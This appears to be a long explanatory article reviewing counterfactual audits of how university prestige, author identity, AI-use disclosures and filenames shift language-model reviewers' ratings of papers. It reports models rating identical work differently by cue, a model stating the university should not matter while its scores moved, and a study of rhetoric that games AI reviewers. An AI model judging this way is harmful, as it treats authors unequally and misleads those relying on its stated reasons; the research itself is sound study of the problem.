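# How prestige, identity and authority cues bias language-model reviewers and judges

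## What a cue is and how its effect on a judge is measured

People increasingly use large language models to review research papers, recommend papers to read, and grade answers written by people or other models. A reader's opinion of a paper can depend on things other than its content, such as the university on the title page. Researchers have studied this in human reviewers for decades, and they now study it in language models too, by keeping the work fixed and changing only the information presented with it.

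A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers or other work. A model reviewer is a model judge that reviews or scores research papers. Developers use model judges to score chatbots on open-ended questions and to provide part of the feedback used to train new models. Many verdicts, such as whether a paper deserves a 6 or a 7, can't be checked against an answer key, so a judge can keep relying on things that shouldn't affect its verdicts without anyone noticing.

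Machine learning research is published mostly through large annual conferences, which in 2026 differ in how much of the reviewing they open to models. AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting one labelled AI review alongside the human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). AAAI is continuing the pilot for 2027. The AI review contains no rating or recommendation, human reviewers see it only after submitting their own, and people make every decision. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, permits limited help from AI tools if reviewers disclose it and submit the assessment they first wrote themselves. The International Conference on Machine Learning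 (ICML) divided its 2026 reviewers between a ban and a permissive policy, which lets a model help a reviewer understand the paper and polish the review but not assess the paper. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken rules they had agreed to. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). NeurIPS is running a trial that randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work with or without a model.

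How much a model learns about the authors depends on the venue. AAAI (2026) uses double-blind review, which hides authors and reviewers from each other, so its submissions carry no names. Many journals use single-blind review, in which the reviewer sees who the authors are, and a reviewer who pastes such a manuscript into a chatbot passes the names on. Other cues are in the text itself, so removing the title page doesn't remove them.

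### Four kinds of cue

A cue is information attached to a piece of work, or a feature of its presentation, that can affect a judgement without changing the substance being judged. A university's name is a clear example, since replacing "Harvard" with "Bridgewater State" at the top of a manuscript changes none of its theorems or measurements.

Cues about who wrote the work include the author's name, employer, career stage and publication record. A statement that an AI system ran the experiments also belongs in this group, because it identifies what did the work. Cues about what the work cites include the standing of the journals in the reference list and, in a graded answer, the mere presence of a reference. These are harder to separate from substance, because a genuine citation can support a claim. Experimenters find invented citations useful because they cannot provide that support.

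A model judge may also score its own writing, and self-preference is its tendency to rate that writing above equally good output from others. The cue can be a label naming the author, or the style of the text if the judge has some ability to recognize its own output (self-recognition). The last kind of cue is assertiveness, which is how confidently a text is worded, whether or not it is correct. For example, "the treatment works" is more assertive than "the treatment appears to work", though both may rest on the same data. People who rate AI output encounter this cue as often as models do.

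### The counterfactual audit

The standard method for measuring a cue's effect comes from studies of hiring discrimination. Researchers send employers job applications, randomly varying the applicant's name or another sign of identity, and compare how often employers call back. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, adapted this design to peer review. They write that a language model is easier to study than an employer in one respect, because it has no memory of earlier requests when each is sent separately. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice the experiment, so hiring researchers need many different résumés, and differences in their quality can get mixed up with the effect of the name. Howell and colleagues could send the same ten manuscripts to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, under every combination of 40 names and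 four universities, 50 times each. This produced 80,000 responses to each of their five questions, not counting the runs with no author shown.

An experiment of this sort is a counterfactual audit: it presents the same work repeatedly and changes only one cue. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, write the model's behaviour as a probability distribution over ratings and comments, given a prompt that contains a paper *p* and author details *m*. The audit holds *p* constant and changes one element of *m*. If *r*(*p*, *m*) is the rating that comes out, the effect of replacing *m* with *m′* on that paper is

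*r*(*p*, *m′*) − *r*(*p*, *m*),

and the average of this difference over all the papers is the figure that most audits report. The rating is usually a hard rating, the single whole-number score that the model outputs, though some audits also calculate a soft rating, the average of all possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives to each.

ICLR now requires authors to include a section on how they used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary but careful study, tests whether the content of that section changes an AI reviewer's rating.

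For their audit, Leysen and colleagues drew 160 ICLR 2027 submissions at random and kept the 150 whose AI-use sections had room for the longest replacement statement. They replaced only the text of that section, keeping its position and typeface so that the rest of the page did not move. The first statement declared no AI use. Others declared help with writing, code and research, or an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments while the authors reviewed each step, and the last declared that AI had written the whole paper. Six AI reviewers, including models from Anthropic and Google, completed 23,652 reviews of these versions on a conference review form. The researchers then compared each paper's rating under the other statements with its rating under the no-AI statement.

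Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's rating. The agent statement significantly lowered the ratings of three of the six reviewers. The statement that AI had done everything lowered all six reviewers' ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Leysen and colleagues included this last statement partly to check that the reviewers were reading the section. Without such a check, a finding of no effect could mean that the model had skipped the cue.

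This design can fail in two ways. First, the judge may already know what the experimenter is trying to vary. GPT-4o-mini correctly named the real authors of six of Howell and colleagues' ten manuscripts. The published versions appeared after its training data ended, but the titles and names had circulated earlier in preprints and news coverage. The researchers altered titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors. Second, changing the cue may also change something else. In the experiment by Leysen and colleagues, the statement that AI wrote everything is the only statement of AI use in which the authors don't take responsibility for the content. That omission might explain part of the large drop in ratings, but the experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use, so the two effects can't be separated.

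Suppose a paper scores half a point higher under a famous university's name than under an obscure one's. The famous name may have raised the score, or the obscure name may have lowered it. To find out, the experimenter needs a blind baseline, the score the paper receives when no author information is shown.

### Gross changes, net changes and chance

A cue can change many ratings while barely changing the average. For example, a judge might rate 100 papers twice, once under a little-known university and once under a famous one. With the famous name, 30 papers gain a point, 20 lose a point and 50 stay the same. The net change is the total gains minus the total losses, divided by the number of papers, which is 0.1 point per paper. The gross change is the number of papers whose rating moved in either direction. Here it is 50, so a paper submitted to this judge has an even chance of getting a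 rating that depends on which university is shown. A second judge that raises ten papers by a point and lowers none has the same net change of 0.1, but a gross change of only ten.

Two common measures are the flip rate and the win rate. The flip rate is the share of choices that change when only the cue changes, so it measures gross change. The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which one version of a work scores above the other. Readers need both versions' win rates to find the direction of the effect, by subtracting one from the other, or how often the scores differed, by adding them. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report both, along with the ties.

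Some of the 50 changes in the imaginary example may be due to chance rather than the university. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give the same paper a 6 once and a 7 the next time. Suppose the first judge rates the 100 papers twice more with the name unchanged, and 20 scores go up and 20 go down. Then 40 scores change even though the cue stays the same, so the famous name accounts for little beyond the ten or so extra gains.

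Judges sometimes give the same paper a different rating when they assess it again. Leysen and colleagues had each reviewer assess every version twice. The two ratings of an unchanged paper differed in 5% and 6% of cases in the two most consistent set-ups, and in 10% to 38% of cases in the others. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number, since chance alone should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave ratings without writing a review, the agent statement lowered the ratings of 44 papers and raised those of only 8.

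Repeated runs are just as necessary for measuring effects on decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer rates every paper and the top 27.4% are accepted, ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate. They gave the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time and checked whether it would still be accepted. Some of these papers would have been rejected on a second reading anyway, so the researchers subtracted the share rejected in a fresh review under the old statement. Across the five set-ups in which the whole-number rating had fallen significantly, the agent statement led to the rejection of between 8 and 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than re-reviewing alone, although one of the five results was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

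Audits typically test several cues on several models, and with enough comparisons some effects will look significant by chance. Leysen and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's method, which keeps the probability of even one false alarm within a group of tests at or below 5%.

Chance matters less for an average over many papers, since random gains and losses cancel. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), an audit of how wording affects AI reviewers, estimated six effects from a single review per paper and then again from the mean of three. The estimates differed by 0.025 points on average and by 0.044 at most. The comparison covered only one model, GPT-5 mini, but it suggests that a single run can be enough to estimate a net effect. A single run isn't enough to identify which papers' scores the cue changed, or how many.

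### Why an honest judge responds to a cue

An unprejudiced judge trying only to estimate each paper's quality as accurately as possible would often let the author's university affect its rating. A rating that changes with the university may sometimes reflect snobbery, but the change does not by itself show it.

Suppose that papers from elite universities have an average quality of 6 and papers from everywhere else an average of 5. Within each group, quality follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The judge reads a paper and forms an impression, which equals the paper's true quality plus a random error. If the error also has a variance of 1, the impression is exactly as noisy as the group is spread out. The best estimate then gives them equal weight:

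estimate = ½ × impression + ½ × group average.

Suppose a judge's impression of a paper is a 7, but the best estimate of its quality is 6.5 if it comes from an elite university and 6 if it comes from elsewhere. A judge that honestly reports its best estimate will then score two identical papers 0.5 apart when only one comes from an elite university.

The gap shrinks if the judge reads more carefully. When quality has a variance of 1 and the reading error has a variance of *v*, the group average receives a weight of *v*/(1 + *v*). If the error variance falls to 1/9, that weight is one tenth, and the same paper scores 6.9 with the elite name and 6.8 without it, a gap of 0.1. A judge that learned nothing from reading the paper would rely entirely on the group averages, leaving the full one-point gap.

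Cues should therefore matter most where work is hard to check. A university's name adds little if a judge can rerun the code or verify each step of a proof, but it may be some of the best evidence available when the judge must decide whether an idea is important. The work judged in peer review seems fairly hard to check. Leysen and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

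The cue improves accuracy only slightly in this example. Suppose half of all papers come from each group, and a second judge ignores the university and pulls every impression towards the overall average of 5.5. With the noisy reading, the second judge's average squared error is about 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the honest judge. With the careful reading, the errors are about 0.102 and 0.100, so a venue that hides names from a careful reviewer loses almost no accuracy.

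All of this assumes that the judge's beliefs about the groups are true, which is doubtful for language models. When Howell and colleagues had an OpenAI model write CVs for their fictional authors, the careers it produced exaggerated real differences linked to prestige and in some respects reversed them. A model may also do nothing like the calculation above, and simply associate famous universities with praise because the two appeared together in its training text. Finding a half-point gap in an audit is not enough to distinguish sensible weighing from mere association. Repeating the audit on work of varying difficulty would help, because a judge that weighs cues sensibly should show a smaller gap when the work is easy to check.

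### When a shift counts as bias

People disagree over whether to call such a shift bias, partly because they use the word for different things. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, and the honest judge in the example is right on average about both elite papers and the rest. On that view, a judge that ignored the university would be discarding evidence. Howell and colleagues start from a definition common in research on peer review, where a reviewer is biased if they are not impartial, meaning that they don't apply the same criteria in the same way to every submission. A judge that gives two identical papers different marks is biased in this sense, even if its marks are right on average. An excellent paper from an obscure university is marked down because other papers from there are weaker.

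Leysen and colleagues address the same objection about AI use, that a reviewer might have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI planned and ran. They answer that a reviewer with doubts should check the evidence, code and data, whereas their AI reviewers lowered the rating without checking any of these. They also ask whether a paper should lose marks because a master's student collected the data instead of the principal investigator. Their argument is strongest when the reviewer can check the work. When checking is impossible, someone who wants the most accurate estimate of the paper's quality can still defend lowering the rating slightly, though someone who wants equal treatment will still object.

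Here, bias means a shift in a judgement that the cue alone causes, even if the shift can be defended. A counterfactual audit measures this shift. Determining whether the shift also makes the judgement less accurate requires independent evidence of the work's quality.

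## Conference papers credited to strong and weak universities

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how university names affect nine model reviewers, using 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They drew twelve papers from each of 21 subject areas, six accepted and six rejected. ICLR's reviewers don't see who the authors are, so the researchers created a single-blind version by placing one invented author and one university under each title, followed by the abstract and the full text. They prompted the models to write a short, highly critical review for a top machine learning conference and give a whole-number rating from 1 to 10.

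Eight of the institutions rank high internationally: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Cambridge, ETH Zurich, TU Munich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Peking and Tsinghua. Eight rank lower: Savannah State and Texas A&M–Kingsville in the United States, Rostock in Germany, Henan in China, Dong A in Vietnam, Lagos in Nigeria, Gondar in Ethiopia and Midlands State in Zimbabwe. Each appeared with one male and one female name common in its country, so every paper had 16 versions credited to strong universities and 16 credited to weak ones. The researchers compared every version in the first group with every version in the second, making 256 comparisons per paper.

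Author names match the university's country, so changing the university can also change the names and the country. For example, Olivia Williams at Cambridge becomes Tatenda Moyo at Midlands State. Half of the weak universities are in countries with no strong university on the list. Some of the gap could be a reaction to the country or the name, but not all of it, because the United States, China and Germany have universities in both groups, with the same author names in each. Papers credited to MIT and Savannah State both list Liam Smith and Olivia Johnson, yet Savannah State had the lowest win rate of all 16 institutions with five of the nine models. With every model, each strong university had a higher win rate than any weak one.

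### Hard and soft ratings

The hard rating comes from a review in which the model always picks its most probable next word, so the random choice of words plays no part. For the soft rating, the researchers keep the comments from that review and look at the probability the model gives to each possible score:

soft rating = Σ *r* × P(*r* | *p*, *m*, *c*), summed over *r* = 1, 2, …, 10,

where *p* is the paper, *m* the author details and *c* the comments.

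Suppose that a model reads a paper credited to a weak university and gives a probability of 0.60 to a 6 and 0.40 to a 7. The soft rating is 0.60 × 6 + 0.40 × 7 = 6.40. When the same paper is credited to a strong university, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and the soft rating is 6.45. Both hard ratings are 6, because 6 is the more likely score in each case. The difference can still matter in practice, because a model that samples its score from these probabilities would output a 7 in 45% of runs instead of 40%, and its average rating over many runs would be 0.05 higher.

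These are the win rates for the accepted papers. The last column, calculated from the others, is the strong universities' share of the comparisons that were not ties.

| Model | Hard: strong / weak / tie (%) | Soft: strong / weak / tie (%) | Strong share without ties, hard / soft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2 | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8 | 74 / 72 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 / 76.9 | 52.8 / 44.5 / 2.7 | 59 / 54 |
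| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 / 95.5 | 52.1 / 35.4 / 12.5 | 56 / 60 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 / 80.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 / 4.9 | 72 / 69 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 / 77.8 | 53.0 / 44.1 / 2.9 | 58 / 55 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5 | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5 | 70 / 63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2 | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5 | 61 / 67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4 | – | 77 / – |
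| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3 / 6.2 / 78.5 | – | 71 / – |

The strong universities had the higher win rate in all nine models, on both accepted and rejected papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also ran a significance test that counts papers instead of comparisons, which matters because the 256 comparisons for each paper reuse the same 32 reviews. The strong universities came out ahead on 64.5% to 94.2% of papers, depending on the model, and none of these figures is likely to be due to chance. Some of the tests rest on few papers, though. One model's 90.5% fits 19 papers out of 21, which implies that the other 231 were ties.

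### The claim that training hides a preference

Ministral 8B gave the strong university a higher hard rating in only 4.3% of comparisons but a higher soft rating in 68.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret this as hidden bias. They suggest that alignment training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid unwanted output, makes the final rating look neutral while the underlying probabilities remain skewed.

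The difference between 4.3% and 68.6% is weak evidence that training removed the preference from the final ratings but left it in the probabilities. Two whole numbers between 1 and 10 are often equal, but two averages calculated to two decimal places rarely are, so soft ratings produce more wins for both sides however the model was trained. Ministral's win rate for weak universities also rose, from 1.5% on hard ratings to 26.6% on soft ratings. Without ties, the strong universities' share of wins was 74% on hard ratings and 72% on soft ratings. Of the seven models with both kinds of rating, five had a higher share on hard ratings for accepted papers, and all seven did for rejected papers. If training had removed the preference only from the final ratings, the soft ratings should favor strong universities more than the hard ratings do, but mostly they favor them less.

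Rounding to a whole number would hide small shifts even in a model without alignment training. A proper test would audit the same model before and after that training, but this audit includes no such comparison.

Soft ratings are still useful. Llama 3.1 70B gave equal hard ratings in 97.2% of comparisons, which alone could suggest that the model ignored the university, but its soft ratings favoured the strong university about twice as often as the weak one. If a conference averaged several randomly sampled reviews from this model, the scores would reflect some of that difference.

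### Direction and size

A win rate shows the direction of an effect but not its size. A soft rating of 6.41 against 6.40 counts as a win, just as 8 against 6 does, so Ministral's 68.6% win rate could reflect a preference of only a hundredth of a point.

The hard ratings are whole numbers, so any two that differ are at least one point apart. If every difference were exactly one point, the average gap on accepted papers would be about 0.18 points for Gemini (0.252 − 0.074), 0.13 for QwQ, 0.03 for Ministral and less than 0.01 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some differences were larger, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that the average effect is small even in the models that respond most.

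Many hard ratings also change for reasons unrelated to prestige. The gender experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues keeps the university fixed and changes only the author's name, for instance from David Brown to Mary Smith. With the author at MIT, QwQ's ratings of accepted papers differed between male and female names in 30.2% of comparisons, almost as often as they differed between strong and weak universities (32.5%). Almost any edit to the author line seems enough to change a borderline rating. The university has a clearer effect on the direction of the change, with a net lead of 12.9 percentage points for strong universities compared with 5.8 for women's names.

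Neither gender was consistently favoured. With the author at Gondar, Mistral Small rated accepted papers higher under a woman's name in 10.1% of comparisons and under a man's in 5.1%. On rejected papers credited to Gondar, Gemini favoured men in 19.0% of comparisons and women in 13.3%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training against social bias may have overcorrected some models, but they didn't test this.

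The models showed little sign of relying less on the university in subject areas where work is easier to check. In learning theory, where papers typically contain proofs, the strong universities' net lead averaged 7.8 percentage points over the nine models, compared with a median of 7.2 across all 21 areas. With only twelve papers per area, this is a weak test, and a model that can check a proof may not do so. The lead was by far the smallest in neuroscience and cognitive science, at 1.4 points, and only three models favoured the strong universities in that area.

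Some of the reviews mention the university. Gemini named weak universities as a possible concern, usually about resources, and never mentioned a strong one. In a review of a paper credited to Savannah State, QwQ wrote that the university "might not be a top institution, but that shouldn't affect the review", and gave the paper a 7. The same paper got an 8 when credited to Tsinghua. QwQ wrote the identical sentence about another paper credited to Savannah State, but rated that paper a point higher than when it was credited to ETH Zurich. Such remarks show that the model registered the university, but not which way the rating will move. In experiments on paper recommendations, models' stated reasons differ even more from their choices.

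### Effects on acceptance

Even a small average gap can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold for each model from its blind baseline, using ICLR's 2025 acceptance rate of 31.7%. They counted how many papers crossed the threshold when an author and university appeared. They report results for four models.

With QwQ, 21.4% of the rejected papers rose above the threshold when the author came from a strong university, and 17.5% did when the author came from a weak one. The university accounts for only the difference, about 4 percentage points. Among accepted papers, 3.2% fell below the threshold with a strong university and 7.9% with a weak one, a difference of nearly 5 points.

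The percentages fit groups of 126 papers, the number of accepted and of rejected papers in the sample, so they convert to whole papers:

| Model | Strong university: gained / lost | Weak university: gained / lost | Net change, strong | Net change, weak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9 / 24 | 6 / 29 | −15 | −23 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 8 / 22 | 4 / 30 | −14 | −26 | 12 |
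| QwQ 32B | 27 / 4 | 22 / 10 | +23 | +12 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 21 / 13 | 13 / 22 | +8 | −9 | 17 |

QwQ accepted more papers when an author was shown, even one from a weak university, and both DeepSeek models accepted fewer. Only Gemini accepted more papers credited to strong universities and fewer credited to weak ones than it did with no author shown. Comparison with the blind baseline therefore doesn't show in general whether a famous name helps or an obscure one hurts.

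A real conference has a roughly fixed number of places. If a model rates everyone's papers higher, the conference has to raise its threshold, and the extra acceptances disappear. The gap between strong and weak universities remains, and it ranges from 8 to 17 papers out of 252, or about 3% to 7%. That is a real disadvantage for a borderline author at Savannah State, though a much smaller one than readers might infer from the 21.4%.

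The researchers describe the threshold as the 31.7th percentile of the ratings. Read literally, that would let about two thirds of papers through, so they presumably counted from the top. They also don't explain how they combined the ratings from eight universities into one decision per paper. They didn't measure how many papers would cross the threshold after a meaningless edit to the prompt, which is another reason to trust the gap more than the separate counts.

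### Career stage and publication record

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested two claims about the author that are more direct than a university affiliation. They described the author as either a senior principal investigator (the head of a research group) or an undergraduate, keeping the name and university fixed. Separately, they credited the author with either 100 publications at top venues or none.

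Across nine models, strong and weak universities, and accepted and rejected papers, the senior author had a higher win rate than the undergraduate in 35 of 36 combinations. The other was a tie for Llama 3.1 70B, at 1.6% each. The effect was largest for Gemini, which rated the senior author higher in 41.3% of cases and the undergraduate higher in 4.8% on accepted papers credited to a strong university. The percentages are consistent with groups of 63 papers, so 1.6% would be a single paper and small differences between models mean little.

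Career stage usually mattered more when the university was weak. In 15 of 18 combinations of model and paper group (accepted or rejected), the senior author's lead over the undergraduate was wider at a weak university than at a strong one. On accepted papers, for example, Mistral Small gave the senior author a net lead of 22 percentage points at a strong university and 38 at a weak one. A judge combining several pieces of evidence might likewise rely more on seniority when the university gives little reassurance. But the pattern didn't hold for publication records, where the lead was wider at strong universities about as often as at weak ones.

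A record of 100 papers gave the author an advantage in all 36 combinations. GPT-4o Mini rated accepted papers from a weak university higher with this long record in 52.4% of cases and never rated them higher without it. On accepted papers, the same model gave strong universities a net lead of only 9.1 percentage points over weak ones. The long record had a much weaker effect on some other models. Macharla Vasu and colleagues write that it won at least 20% to 50% of comparisons in every model, but their detailed results show 6.3% to 11.1% for Ministral 8B.

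We can't conclude from these larger effects that a publication record is a worse source of bias than a university, because this experiment compares an extraordinary career with no career at all, while the university experiment compares ordinary members of two groups. A long record at selective venues is also better evidence of research ability than an employer's name, so an accurate judge would respond to it more, though the audit can't show whether the models respond too much. Publication counts can also affect a review only if the reviewer sees them. Title pages don't list them, but a journal's submission system might supply them, and a model with web access could look them up.

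### Other papers, fields and models

All the papers come from machine learning, and all the authors are invented and work alone. Research papers often have several authors from different institutions, and the audit did not test how a model would treat, for example, a professor at MIT writing with a student at Rostock.

The models are also old. Macharla Vasu and colleagues write that all nine came out before the ICLR 2025 submission deadline, which would mean that none had seen the papers in training. That can't be right for the two DeepSeek models, because the deadline was in autumn 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Having seen a paper in training would probably affect a model's ratings of it similarly under every university, so it wouldn't by itself create a gap, but it could make the model less responsive to the invented author.

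Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, avoided the problem by using 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, which are newer than the two models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi removed acknowledgements and reference lists, which can give away the real authors, and averaged the ratings from three reviews of each version of a paper. Qwen's mean rating was 7.43 with no author shown, 7.44 with authors at prestigious institutions and 7.38 with authors at obscure ones. Pixtral's means were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi concludes that identity had no effect.

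The two audits' results are more similar than their conclusions. Alharbi's differences between prestigious and obscure institutions, 0.06 and 0.05 points, have the same direction as those in the earlier audit and fall within the range estimated above from its hard ratings, from less than 0.01 to about 0.18. These differences are tiny on a ten-point scale, but the two models used little of that scale. Working from the text alone, they gave average ratings between 7.0 and 7.2 to every group of papers, from those that human reviewers had rated 3.4 on average to those they had rated 6.8. A model that barely separates good papers from bad ones is poorly suited to detecting modest effects. Alharbi's obscure institutions were also fictitious, so the audit tests how a model responds to an unfamiliar name, not to a university it associates with low standing.

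To test whether a famous institution makes models less careful, Alharbi also inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers. The institution made no significant difference to how many errors the models found. However, with an ordinary prompt they found only 12.1% of the errors, which left little room for a drop.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) attached invented CVs, impressive or weak, to 500 abstracts from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology. The CVs shifted scores in similar ways across all five fields, and the smaller of the four models resisted better than the larger ones. The university audit found no such difference by size in Llama 3.1, where the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions had almost the same small net lead on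 accepted papers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the affiliations shown to five open-source models, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite it as a case where the bias may be weak or absent. Audits of economics papers and of manuscripts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found clearer effects.

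None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026. The nearest test on such models is *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), which had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four of Popov's own documents, including an exam answer and a piece on junior chess in Wales. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_Chen". Each model rated each version 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10. Files with a person's name scored slightly higher than files without one. Averaged over the documents, Claude and Gemini scored "Chen" about 0.05 points lower than "Sergey", and GPT scored the two the same.

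Effects on individual documents were larger than the averages. Gemini scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but scored an extract from a book 0.35 points lower. In a follow-up with 90 texts written by language models, Popov found that about 63% of the variance due to filenames was the same for every text for GPT and Gemini, but only 18% for Claude; the rest depended on the text. If universities work the same way, individual papers could gain or lose substantially even when the average effect is close to zero. But a filename is a much weaker cue than an affiliation, and Popov's documents are not research papers, so the size of the university effect in current models is still unknown.

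## Papers reviewed with and without an author's name

Three audits in other fields include a blind baseline, which can help separate the benefit of a famous university from the harm of an obscure one. They cover economics papers, papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and research on organ transplants.

### Economics papers under eminent and random names

Most economics journals use single-blind review, in which reviewers can see who wrote a paper. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested how names affect a model's ratings. They took three recent papers from each of 110 journals and made 27 versions of each paper. Ten versions carried the name of an eminent economist, five men and five women chosen using the rankings of RePEc, a database of economics research. Ten carried a randomly generated name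 with no academic position, six carried an institution, and one was blind.

Each of four models rated all 8,910 versions once, acting as a reviewer for one of the five leading economics journals. The scale ran from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). In the table below, the rows for names and institutions give the average change from the blind version. The last four rows compare papers from lower-ranked journals with papers from the top 25, controlling for length and field. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

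| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent men | +0.393* | +0.026 | +0.401* | +0.230* |
| Eminent women | +0.289* | −0.039 | +0.347* | +0.181* |
| Random male names | +0.085* | −0.053 | +0.014 | +0.029 |
| Random female names | +0.103* | −0.081* | +0.029 | +0.040 |
| MIT | +0.221* | +0.115* | +0.118* | +0.109* |
| Harvard | +0.242* | +0.082 | +0.118* | +0.179* |
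| London School of Economics | +0.145* | −0.012 | +0.055 | +0.070* |
| University of Cape Town | +0.052 | −0.061 | −0.045 | +0.030 |
| Nanyang Technological University | +0.033 | +0.033 | −0.045 | +0.070* |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.030 | −0.148* | −0.082* | −0.015 |
| Journals ranked 26–50 | −0.295* | −0.417* | −0.396* | −0.131* |
| Journals ranked 51–75 | −0.302* | −0.351* | −0.494* | −0.086 |
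| Journals ranked 76–100 | −0.465* | −0.609* | −0.584* | −0.268* |
| Unranked journals | −1.185* | −1.443* | −1.445* | −1.009* |

The abstract lists three models that favour elite institutions and omits Claude, but the introduction includes all four. The results for MIT support the introduction. But Claude's increase for Harvard is significant only at the 10% level, and Claude gave papers from the London School of Economics no increase.

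GPT-4o-mini rated papers higher under all ten kinds of label than in the blind version, even when the label was the name of a random person with no academic position. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that random names made no detectable difference, but their table contradicts this for GPT-4o-mini. The blind baseline is a weakness because all ten differences use the same 330 blind ratings, one per paper. If those ratings happened to come out low, every label would appear to raise ratings.

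Comparing the institutions with each other avoids this problem, because the blind ratings cancel out. The three elite institutions average higher ratings than the other three, by 0.16 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 for Gemma, 0.12 for Claude and 0.09 for Llama. On this measure, Claude favours elite institutions about as much as the other models do, and roughly half of its gap comes from lower ratings for the less famous three. However, the elite institutions are all in the United States or Britain, and the others are in South Africa, Singapore and Thailand, so some of the gap may be due to country rather than prestige.

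Eminent names had a larger effect than institutions on every model except Claude. Papers scored higher under eminent men's names than under random male names, by 0.39 points with Gemma, 0.31 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.20 with Llama and 0.08 with Claude. These differences compare eminent economists with complete outsiders. An earlier version of the experiment included lesser-known economists, and the models rated eminent economists above them too.

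GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Llama also rated eminent women significantly lower than eminent men. The researchers call this a penalty for women, but the five women may be less famous than the five men. The random names, which aren't famous, produced no similar gap.

The journal rows help in judging how large these effects are. GPT-4o-mini's increase for an eminent man, 0.39 points, is larger than its gap between papers from the top 25 journals and those from journals ranked 51 to 75. Its increase for MIT, 0.22 points, is about three quarters of that gap. Both increases are much smaller than the 1.19-point gap between the top journals and the unranked ones.

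The effect of a name looks large in this comparison partly because the models give such similar ratings to papers from higher- and lower-ranked journals. Llama gave all 1,220 papers an average of 5.72 out of 6, which left it almost no room to rate the best ones higher. Journal rank is also only a rough guide to the quality of a single paper, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge.

### PNAS papers under four universities

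Howell and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini, but they asked it for decisions as well as scores. Of the ten PNAS papers they used, four are from the physical sciences (which they define to include mathematics, computing and engineering), three from biology and medicine, and three from the social sciences. The four universities are all American. Two, including Stanford, are prestigious, and two, including California State University, Stanislaus, are less so.

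In the role of an editor, the model scored each paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to desk-reject it, which means turning it down without sending it to reviewers. In the role of a specialist reviewer, it scored the paper again, wrote comments and recommended for or against rejection. The reviewer also received abstracts of recent PNAS papers in the same field, to calibrate its standards. The five questions produced 402,500 responses, of which 2,500 came from blind versions. These are the simple averages:

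| | Blind | Prestigious university | Less prestigious university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's score | 81.4 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Reviewer's score | 71.8 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 8.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% |

Howell and colleagues report that showing a name lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points. This estimate comes from a regression whose reference author is a white man at a prestigious university. The raw average rejection rates for blind and named papers differ by 1.5 points. The researchers describe the 1.7-point drop as roughly 25%, relative to the overall rejection rate of 6.7%. The drop is closer to a fifth of the 8.2% rate for blind papers.

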